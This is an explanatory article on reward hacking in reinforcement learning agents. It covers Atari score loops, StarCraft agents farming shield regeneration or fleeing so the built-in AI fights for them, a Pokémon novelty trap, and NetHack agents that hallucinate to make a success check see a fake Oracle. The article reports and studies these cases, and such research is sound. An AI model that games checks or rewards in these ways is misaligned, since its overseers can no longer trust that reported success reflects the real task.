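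### Bank Heist, Kangaroo and Elevator Action: small loops

Toromanoff and colleagues trained two agents, the standard Rainbow and their own improved version, on 61 Atari games for 200 million frames each. In some games, an agent quickly found a loop that kept giving a small reward and repeated it for the rest of training. The researchers explain the game rule behind the loop only for Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the level changes. The agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out.

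Toromanoff and colleagues report "very similar" behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, but don't identify the rewards. Elsewhere they mention that in Kangaroo the agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the second. They trained each algorithm only once on most games, so it's unclear how regularly the loops appear. Still, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham are also on the 2016 list of score exploits, which they don't cite. Since two groups using different algorithms noticed odd behaviour in the same three games, the cause may well lie in how those games award points.

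Unlike the CoastRunners boat, the Bank Heist agent did not reach a good score by looping. The loop therefore looks like a failure to explore, and an agent that had learned to play the later levels should abandon it for more points.

But the agent was trained on clipped rewards, not the total score, so a large reward for reaching a new level would have counted no more than another small bonus. Toromanoff and colleagues raise this possibility for Kangaroo. If the small bonus was close by and the next level took a long time to reach, looping could have been the best policy under the clipped reward, and a more capable agent would then have looped too. Nobody seems to have calculated whether looping was the best policy.

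The time rules used by Toromanoff and colleagues also favoured loops. Many researchers stop a game after 30 minutes, but this team allowed up to 100 hours because human records can take several hours to set. To deal with games that got stuck, they ended an episode after five minutes without any reward. A loop that gives points every few seconds never triggers this rule, so, as in the lagoon, the agent can repeat it more times when the game runs longer.

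In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer. A person knows what fuel is for, but the agents shot it, did not learn that collecting it was useful, and soon died. An agent that understood the game would score more by collecting the fuel, so shooting it is a mistake even when judged by points alone.

### What later Atari agents changed

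Van Hasselt and colleagues later replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales the values the network is trained to predict so that they have an average of zero and a standard spread. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. With Pop-Art, their Ms. Pac-Man agent began to hunt ghosts. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. Its scores were much higher in some games and much lower in others.

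*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied Pop-Art to a single agent that played all 57 games. Its median score was 101% of the human baseline without clipping and 110% with it. Without Pop-Art, the same agent scored about 60% with clipping and almost nothing without it, which helps explain why researchers kept using clipping for so long despite its drawbacks.

Most later agents that used unclipped rewards, including DeepMind's Agent57, instead compressed the values the network had to predict, shrinking large values much more than small ones but keeping them in order. A square root, for example, turns 1,600 into 40 and 25 into 5, so the ghost still counts for more than the pellet.

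These changes deal with Bowling and might help with Kangaroo. They bring the reward closer to the game's score, but they can't fix flaws in the score itself. Both Q\*bert exploits appeared without clipping, as did the deaths in Road Runner. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that agents trained on unclipped rewards went for whatever earned the most points, "sometimes even at the cost of the main game objective". In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then went to where enemies appear, to kill them for points as they arrived, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility had worn off.

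Other researchers worked on exploration. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N + 0.01}}$$

Here N estimates how often the agent has seen similar screens, and β sets the size of the bonus. Their DQN-based agent used a β of 0.05, so a completely new screen was worth 0.5 and one with an estimated count of 100 was worth about 0.005. An agent in a loop earns less of this bonus as the screens become familiar, but it keeps earning the game's own reward, which can be a full point each time after clipping. It therefore has to find many new screens for leaving the loop to be worthwhile.

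The results for A3C were mixed in the four games that Toromanoff and colleagues later linked to loops and for which Bellemare and colleagues report scores:

| Game | A3C | A3C with exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Krull | 7,263 | 7,588 |
| Bank Heist | 1,072 | 992 |
| Tutankham | 250 | 133 |

With the bonus, scores rose enormously in Kangaroo, where A3C had barely scored, but fell in Bank Heist and Tutankham. These averages can't show whether any agent was looping. Someone would have to watch the agents play to find out.

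Toromanoff and colleagues also replaced the usual human baseline, which came from players far below record level, with world records. On that scale, their improved agent's median score was only about 3% of the way from random play to the record. Comparing agents with record-holders makes it harder to mistake a high-scoring loop for mastery, because a record-holder has usually found a better strategy. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) uses the same scale and puts Agent57, after 100 billion frames, at 118% in Alien and 28% in Amidar. But records are still measured in points, so an agent that beat one by exploiting a bug would count as superhuman.

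### The program that paused Tetris

Some researchers have trained Atari agents on people's comparisons of short clips instead of the score. Earlier, Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, presented a method for automating Nintendo Entertainment System games without a hand-written score. One program infers what counts as progress from a short recording of a person's button presses. A second program then uses an emulator to try different sequences of button presses and search for ones that produce more progress.

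The inferred objective is a set of lexicographic orderings on locations in the game's memory. Each ordering compares the first value and looks at the next only if the first is tied, as a dictionary does with letters. In a platform game, it might compare the level number first and then the distance travelled. Murphy says the approach works on dozens of games without modification, although he calls some of the results "hilariously bad".

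Tetris was one of the games the program played badly. It stacked the pieces poorly, and when it was about to lose, it paused the game and never resumed. This was presumably because losing would have undone some of what it counted as progress, while pausing changed nothing. The program had learned only which numbers tended to go up in the recording, not that the person playing was trying to keep the game going.

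So the objective was wrong even though nobody had written it by hand. A program that stacked well would have had no reason to pause until it was about to lose, so poor play brought the problem on sooner. Some Atari agents behave similarly with an ordinary score. Toromanoff and colleagues note that in Tennis, where an untrained agent loses many more points than it wins, agents learn not to serve. Their five-minute rule would end such a game, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to play unless stopping also carried a penalty.

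Murphy's program had more information about what a person wanted than the Tennis agents did, because it had learned from someone's play. But its objective was set before it started playing, and it could not learn from anyone's reaction to the pause.

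## Bonuses added by researchers in StarCraft, Pokémon Red, Minecraft and Dota 2

Many Atari games award points every few seconds. In other games, the outcome researchers care about happens at most once, at the end. If reaching the goal takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an untrained agent choosing at random will reach it about once in a trillion attempts.

Rewards can be even rarer in real games. According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent playing Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward such as a gym badge. Finishing the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that researchers usually train agents on its score instead. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning from wins and losses alone "prohibitively hard" in most of the StarCraft battles that researchers use as a standard test.

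This is why researchers add shaping rewards. Unlike the designers of Atari games, they know that an agent will train on the rewards they write, but agents have exploited these too. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their report that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar danger in giving a robot footballer a bonus for reaching the ball, since it can earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

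### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Klassen gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each step costs 1 point, except the last step, into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, a researcher adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point each time. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that keeps doing this will eventually collect more points than it would by going to the goal.

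The remedy is to charge 3 points for every step back. Going forward and back then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the researcher added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, add the bonus

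$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, write out the discounted bonuses for the first two steps. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same thing happens at every later step, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

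If the game goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within a fixed range, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. Klassen shows that the bonus also lowers the long-run value of every action in a given state s by Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. Nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal.

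With discounting, an agent can still receive a positive bonus for going nowhere. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent stands in a state with a potential of −100. Each step it stays there earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100, or 1 point. These points give it no reason to stay, because their discounted total is 100 even if it stands there for ever. An agent that walks to a goal with a potential of zero also collects exactly 100 in bonuses, however long it takes, and it gets the reward for reaching the goal as well.

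Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the game, any bonus that can't be written in this form may make a worse policy optimal. Such a bonus can still be harmless in some games, but a researcher has to know something about the particular game to be sure.

A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a state. One of the original test problems was a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The researchers set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The potential was −10 eight steps from the goal and −8.75 seven steps away, so the agent gained 1.25 points by moving closer and lost 1.25 by moving back. In a second problem, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential depended on how many it had collected,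 so the state had to record the flags.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the theorem applies only to games that never end or that end in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. If training stops after 100 steps, the leftover term 0.99¹⁰⁰ × Φ(s) is about 37% of the final state's potential, so the agent has a reason to be in a high-potential state when time runs out. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes this incentive.

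The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in current systems both the agent and the information used to guide it change during training. Researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that vary over time, and one group proposed a way to convert any bonus into this form. Another group then showed that the conversion could still change the best policy. They suggested gradually shrinking the bonuses to zero by the end of training.

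Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the bonus won't change which policy is best under the original reward. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon would still have been worth more than finishing, even with a potential-based bonus for progress around the course.

### StarCraft: letting the enemy recover

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a set of 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side and sees only what is near that soldier. The game's built-in AI controls the other side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

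SMAC offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its designers recommend a shaped reward. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual values of the shaped reward as one point for each point of damage, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning.

In StarCraft, soldiers of the Protoss race have shields that an attacker must remove before it can damage their health. The shields grow back if nobody attacks for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that his team's agents learned not to kill a Protoss soldier when they could, but to let its shield recover and then damage it again, over and over.

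The table shows two of these cycles for an enemy with 50 points of shield, first under a reward that counts only damage and then under one that also penalizes recovery.

| Event | Damage only | Recovery charged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents remove the shield | +50 | +50 |
| Shield grows back | 0 | −50 |
| Agents remove it again | +50 | +50 |
| Shield grows back again | 0 | −50 |
| Total | +100 | 0 |

If we ignore discounting, the second column is a potential-based bonus whose potential is minus the enemy's remaining shield and health. It still rewards the agents for damage, but each point of shield or health counts only once in the final total.

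Whether another cycle pays under the first column depends on how long the shield takes to recover. Suppose one enemy is left, with no shield and 100 points of health. Killing it at once earns 100 for the damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, or 310. Waiting for the shield to return adds 50 and delays everything. If the wait lasts k steps, and the attacks themselves take no time, it pays when

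$$360\,\gamma^k > 310$$

With γ at 0.99, the value Samvelyan and colleagues used in their published experiments, this holds for waits of up to 14 steps. If one wait is worthwhile, so is the next, because the agents face the same choice each time the shield is gone. They would put off winning until the time limit was near, and would lose if they misjudged it. When several enemies recover at once, each wait yields more damage points, so a longer wait can be worthwhile.

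A bonus for damage can also favour the wrong policy without any loop. Suppose there are five enemies, each with 50 points of shield and 100 of health, and no team lets shields regenerate to damage them again. A win is worth 5 × 160 + 200 = 1,000 points. A cautious team that always kills four enemies and then loses earns 640. A bolder team that wins half its battles, and earns only 200 points in the others, averages 600. Ignoring discounting, training would favour the cautious team's policy because it scores higher, even though it never wins. SMAC's designers recommend comparing methods mainly by the percentage of battles won, which would be 0% for the cautious team and 50% for the bolder one.

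*Shapley Machine* (2025) describes a version in which the total reward is scaled so that the maximum in each battle is 20. If the maximum counts each enemy's shield only once, a team that farms shields for long enough will exceed it. A score of 25, for example, would be a useful warning if someone checked the scores.

### StarCraft: leaving the battlefield

Jakob Foerster, another member of the SMAC team, described a different failure to Dharna and colleagues. In early experiments without reward shaping, the agents' rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their soldiers. StarCraft's own AI then took over and fought the battle fairly well, so the agents earned more by leaving than by fighting themselves.

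A potential function would not have helped here, because the reward was for winning and there was no bonus to correct. The soldiers did win, but the researchers hadn't written down that the agents should do the fighting. They fixed the problem by changing how the simulator handled its boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that if the team had instead penalised agents for handing over control, the case would have counted as a flawed reward.

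The published version of SMAC restricts the built-in AI in another way. In ordinary StarCraft, an idle soldier automatically fights back when attacked, so an agent could get some of the benefit of the built-in AI by standing still. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the agents' soldiers so that agents would have to find good tactics themselves.

### Pokémon Red: water and flowers

Some bonuses reward an agent for finding anything new, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what counts as progress. Peter Whidden used such a bonus when he began training an agent to play Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player explores a large world and captures creatures to use in battles. His program kept a collection of shrunken screen images. At each step, if the current screen differed enough from every image in the collection, the program rewarded the agent and added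 the new screen.

At first this worked well, and the agent quickly found its way out of the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found that the combination of animated water, flowers and people walking around there kept producing screens that the program counted as new. He explained to Dharna and colleagues that the agent could earn more of this reward by staying there than by setting off for the next town.

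The agent can keep finding new screens without moving, because the number of combinations grows quickly when several things move independently. If the water has 8 frames of animation, the flowers have 4, and two people can each stand in 20 places, there are 8 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 12,800 different screens. Walking to the next town may produce fewer new screens and is harder to learn.

Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. However, a higher threshold can also miss real discoveries, such as a new room that looks much like an old one. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent given a description of the scene instead of raw pixels would not have been distracted by the flowers' exact appearance, but they warn that it might find some other endless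 source of novelty in the descriptions.

A bonus like Whidden's isn't a difference between fixed potentials, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. The agent gets a reward only the first time it sees a screen, so the reward depends on the agent's history. The agent also never loses that reward later.

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines and colleagues used more conventional bonuses to train an agent that got as far as completing Cerulean City, an early part of the game. When they varied the bonuses to test the effect of each, they found that agents exploited particular reward signals.

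### Minecraft: items nobody crafted

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools that let them gather better materials. *Video PreTraining* (2022), an OpenAI project also led by Bowen Baker, set its agents the goal of making a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long chain of these steps. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate people in online videos of the game, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for obtaining the items along the way, from logs and planks to iron tools.

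A reward of this kind is based on what is in the agent's inventory, so the agent gets the same bonus whether it crafted an item or got it some other way. In this project, some items did appear in the inventory without being crafted. An agent that learns to get items this way earns the bonus for a step without learning the step, and may then be unable to make the next item.

OpenAI also trained the imitation model further on videos of people playing the early part of the game, before starting reinforcement learning. The resulting agent avoided the trap, probably because it could already craft the basic items properly, so it earned those rewards by real crafting from the beginning and had less to gain from the trap. The reward was no better, but imitation had changed where the search began, as it might have done for the CoastRunners boat. This may be more reliable in Minecraft, because proper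 crafting also leads to the larger rewards for later items.

### How experts choose their bonuses

These cases come from people who noticed something odd and reported it. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the design process directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

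They then gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's goal is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

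The simplest correct reward is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added something else. Fifty-three percent of them submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of food and water, the best policy under their reward was worse at avoiding hunger than the best policy under the simple reward.

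One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these scores is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

A rough calculation shows why, at least when the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on this participant's grid. Drinking for ever earns 0.3 per step. On a trip to the food, the agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way if it doesn't become thirsty. It can then eat for about 10 steps, earning 10, before it becomes thirsty and walks back nine steps at −1 each. The whole trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. The agent would usually become thirsty before it reached the food and earn even less.

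Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked situations in this way, while only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time. Someone who gives 0.3 for not being thirsty probably means that drinking is a useful step towards eating, but the agent gets another 0.3 at every time step while it stays at the water. A potential-based bonus would be closer to what the participant meant, because it would add reward once when the agent became less thirsty and subtract it when the thirst returned.

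Testing a reward may not reveal the mistake. Of the 30 participants, 25 chose rewards that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 chose ones that also worked when they were in opposite corners. Food and water were placed randomly each time a participant trained an agent, and participants tried only about four different rewards on average, so someone could easily see a few successes and stop.

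Trial and error also tends to produce rewards that suit one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and for each factor ranked the rewards by how well the agents avoided hunger. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One participant tried a reward that later scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm, then submitted another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The researchers recommend writing one reward to define the task and another to help the agent learn, and judging success by the first.

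The study covers a single toy problem, and its experts included 17 PhD students and 7 advanced undergraduates, so the 53% shouldn't be read as a failure rate for professional projects. An hour is also much less time than a research team would spend. But a real game has far more than four situations to reward, and it usually has no exact solution to check the result against.

### OpenAI Five's hand-weighted reward

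With all this in mind, one might expect a reward with many hand-chosen bonuses to fail in a game as complicated as Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five trained on such a reward and beat the reigning world champions, the team OG, in April 2019. OpenAI's paper on the project, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), lists the weights. These are some of them:

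| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |
| Each point of experience gained | 0.002 |
| Death of the agent's own hero | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

Other terms track the hero's health and its mana, the energy it spends on spells. Killing an enemy carries a penalty because the kill already earns rewards for gold and experience. If it brings 300 of each, those two terms add 2.4 points, and the penalty reduces the total to 1.8.

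The bonus for destroying a barracks is larger than the reward for winning, but destroying one helps a team to win, and a barracks doesn't grow back as the targets in CoastRunners do. The health term goes down when a hero is hurt and up when it heals, so an agent can't gain much by getting hurt and healing repeatedly. Bonuses for gold and experience are riskier because a hero can keep collecting both for as long as the game lasts.

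OpenAI made three adjustments that limit this. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own. The agents trained mostly against copies of themselves, so if both teams peacefully collected gold at the same rate, neither gained any reward from it. OpenAI also reduced every reward except the one for winning or losing by 40% for each ten minutes of game time. A steady income that lasted forever would then add up to less reward than 20 minutes of the same income at its starting value. Lastly, each hero's reward included a share of its team's average, and OpenAI raised this share during training so that heroes would first learn basic skills and later put the team first.

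The opponent probably mattered at least as much. A Dota team that farms gold and neglects its base will lose to one that attacks, whereas nobody could interrupt the boat in the lagoon. As the opposing copies improved, they became better at punishing this neglect. OpenAI could also check the agents independently of the bonuses by counting wins against human teams.

OpenAI didn't separately test which of these choices prevented exploits, so their importance is partly a guess. The designers' knowledge may also have helped, since team members who knew Dota wrote the reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes afterwards.

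An agent could learn to play the simpler, one-against-one version of Dota 2 without bonuses. OpenAI trained one on wins and losses alone, and it reached roughly the level of a semi-professional player. But it learned about ten times more slowly than the agents with bonuses and ended up weaker than OpenAI's best one-against-one agent.

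## NetHack: farming the score and hallucinating the goal

NetHack is a single-player dungeon game from 1987. To win, the player goes down through about 50 levels, completes a quest, retrieves an amulet and then "ascends". Each game generates a new dungeon, and death is permanent. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps.

The NetHack score, which researchers use as a reward in place of winning, rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a deeper level. Good players tend to score highly. In a sample of 20,000 winning games by people, the average score was 6.98 million (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. A program can also pass 30,000 points and still be far from winning.

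### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

Hambro and colleagues ran a competition in 2021 to see whether any program could win NetHack. Entrants could train an agent or write its rules of play by hand, and the program had to play whatever type of character the game gave it. The organisers ranked the entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. The contest ran for 144 days and received 631 submissions. No program came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

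Ranking programs by median score rewards caution. Suppose one program scores 5,000 in every game, while another scores 1,000 in six games out of ten and 100,000 in the other four. The second has a mean of 40,600 but a median of 1,000, so it ranks below the first. Entrants who wanted to place well therefore had a strong reason to improve their weakest games and little reason to improve their best ones.

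Hambro and colleagues noticed several strategies that fit this incentive. Some programs deliberately stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where weak characters such as the Tourist are safer. A program that stays there can keep killing easy monsters for points, but it can't reach the amulet. It also tends to run out of food, because it finds little without exploring, and starvation was a very common cause of death. Other programs ended a game once they passed a certain score, which saved time for the remaining games.

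The organisers say they "sometimes" saw these behaviours, not that the highest-scoring programs generally camped on the early levels. The winner, AutoAscend, reached level 10 in some of its better games. When a hand-written program did camp on the early levels, its programmers, rather than a learning algorithm, had found the loophole by reading the competition's rules and responding sensibly to them.

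Scripted programs took the top three places overall. AutoAscend had a median score of 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues describe as only just above a beginner's. With a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, it passed 30,000 points in about one game in 20. Its overall median was nearly three times that of RAPH, which won the prize for programs that used a neural network. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap between scripted and neural programs at more than four times. They probably mean programs that learned everything, since RAPH used a trained network only for fighting and hand-written rules for the rest.

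AutoAscend switches between strategies. It explores a level until it notices a monster, then fights, stopping if it urgently needs healing. It eats fresh corpses that are safe, falls back on stored food when hungry, and prays only when it is about to faint and at least 500 turns have passed since its last prayer. A learning agent would have to discover rules like these from a score that hunger doesn't affect until the character dies. One of the learned baselines spent much of its training exploring the game's menus.

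Piterbarg and colleagues tried to close the gap by having networks imitate AutoAscend. They recorded about 110,000 of its games, more than 3 billion steps, and noted which of its 11 strategies had chosen each action. A network that predicted the strategy first and then the action scored 40% more on average than one that predicted only the action. Larger networks and further training on the game's score also helped, but none of the networks matched AutoAscend. Scores improved so slowly with extra data that the researchers doubt more data alone would close the gap.

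### Motif: a reward from a language model's opinions

A person who has never played NetHack would still guess that opening a door is more promising than walking into a wall. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to give an agent this kind of common sense by turning the judgments of Llama 2, a large language model from Meta, into a reward.

Klissarov and colleagues started by collecting the short event messages, such as "The door opens," that NetHack shows on 10% to 20% of its screens. They trained an ordinary agent on the game's score for a billion steps with each of ten random seeds, and recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps. This gave them messages from both poor and fairly competent play.

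They then showed Llama 2 pairs of messages and asked it, for each pair, to summarise what it knew about NetHack, explain how it understood the two messages, and choose the better one or neither. Llama 2 did not see the map or choose any moves. Next, they fitted a reward model to its choices with the same comparison formula that researchers use for people's judgements. When Llama 2 chose neither message, the fitting pushed the two messages' rewards closer together.

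The researchers didn't use the reward model's output directly. If r is the reward for a message and N is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the current game, the agent receives

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r / N^{\beta} & \text{if } r \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold ε removes the rewards for messages that Llama 2 showed little preference for, where its choices were probably noisy. Dividing by the count reduces the reward each time a message is repeated. Suppose a message is worth 2 points and β is 1. Its first appearance earns 2 points, its second earns 1 and its tenth earns 0.2, so 100 appearances earn about 10 points instead of 200. If β is 2, the total never exceeds about 3.3.

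An agent that collected one bonus over and over, as in Bank Heist, would soon earn very little from this reward. But the count applies to the exact message, so "$ - 2 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces." are counted separately. Small variations could therefore renew the reward, as the animated water did in Pokémon Red.

Klissarov and colleagues trained some agents on this reward alone and others on a weighted sum of this reward and the game score. Agents trained only on this reward scored higher than agents trained only on the score. Agents trained on both did best.

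The agents' behaviour explains much of this result. An agent trained only on the score rushed downstairs, because it earned points for each new level and for the gold it found there. Deeper levels had stronger monsters, and the agent arrived without enough experience to fight them. The agents trained on Llama 2's opinions killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and were less likely to kill their own pets. A higher-scoring policy clearly existed, but the rushing agents failed to learn it, like the Road Runner agents that never mastered the second level.

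However, Llama 2's judgement still depended partly on the score. The standard prompt described good play as including maximising the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon. Without these hints, the agents still did well but scored noticeably less. The messages Llama 2 judged also came from agents trained on the score. Because the researchers measured success by the score, the comparison can't show whether its judgements led to play that a person would call good for other reasons.

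A small change to the prompt could also steer the agents. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to prefer players who maximise their gold, the resulting agents collected 106% more gold than agents trained with a prompt that gave no hints. A preference for combat led to 150% more kills, and a preference for going down led to 17% more descents. But some of the messages with the highest rewards were not signs of success. The combat version gave high rewards to "You hit the newt." but also to "You miss the newt." In both the gold and the descent versions, one of the most highly rewarded messages was "In what direction?", which the game displays when a command needs a direction. An agent can presumably trigger this message without going anywhere, although it would earn less each time.

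### Hallucinating the Oracle

In one of the test tasks, the agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent earns 50 points for finding her and nothing for getting closer. Before the *Motif* paper, nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without recordings of expert play. In the paper's first version, from September 2023, agents trained on both the task's reward and Llama 2's judgments succeeded about 30% of the time.

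Klissarov and colleagues found that these agents almost never left the first level. An agent would survive there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould and ate the corpse. While a character hallucinates, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success read the displayed symbol, so it rewarded the agent.

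The agent had to leave the monster alive because it was unlikely to see the Oracle in the turn or two it would get if it killed the monster at once. As a rough estimate, if a hallucinating player sees each monster as one of 400 creatures, chosen at random again every turn, the chance of seeing the Oracle is 0.25% on any one turn, about 12% over 50 turns, and about 53% over 300 turns.

Dharna and colleagues describe this as using hallucinations "to feign success". The phrase suggests an intention to deceive, which the experiment gives no reason to assume. The check did not distinguish a displayed Oracle from a real one, so either counted as success under the reward.

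The obvious fix is to count finding the Oracle as success only when the agent isn't hallucinating. Klissarov and colleagues tried this, and their agents still did well, although they succeeded less often. So the agents could learn the intended task, but the flawed check had led them to a different solution.

The researchers call the general problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each produce good behaviour on their own but bad behaviour when an agent trains on their sum. As evidence, they report that agents trained only on the task's reward never discovered the hallucination trick, while agents trained only on Llama 2's opinions generally played as a person might want.

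This description makes the task's reward look slightly better than it was. Agents trained on that reward alone found neither the Oracle nor the trick, because they learned nothing useful. The check was just as easy to exploit, but they couldn't survive for thousands of turns, kill a mould and wait beside a hostile monster. With Llama 2's opinions added, agents learned to survive, and this skill let them exploit a flaw that had been there from the beginning. Klissarov and colleagues similarly write that the added reward creates new capabilities, which an agent can then use to exploit the other reward.

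Llama 2 would have struggled to prevent this because it compared single messages, and nothing is obviously wrong with killing a monster or eating its corpse. The problem was visible only in the whole sequence, combined with the agent never going downstairs. A judge who watched an entire game might have noticed it.

The trick also depended on the wording of the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2, with almost the same meaning, and trained new agents on the resulting reward. These agents went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. The two prompts had led to similar results on the ordinary score task, so the scores gave no reason to expect this difference.

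### Whether stronger agents exploit more

The Oracle agents exploited the check because they had become more capable, whereas more capable agents would probably have stopped dying on purpose in Road Runner. A stronger agent is more likely to find an exploit that is the best policy under the reward, but it should abandon an exploit if another policy earns more reward.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this more systematically. They used simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes, along with the Atari game River Raid. For each, they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed version of it, with nine flawed versions in all. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and measured how well the agents did on the true ones.

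Some of the flawed rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Some replaced a consideration with a similar one, such as using average speed instead of commuting time, and others measured the right thing in only part of the simulation. The researchers varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, the largest of which had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows where larger networks did worse on the true reward, and where the decline came with a sudden change in behaviour.

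| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
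| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, the agent controls cars trying to join a busy highway from a ramp. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

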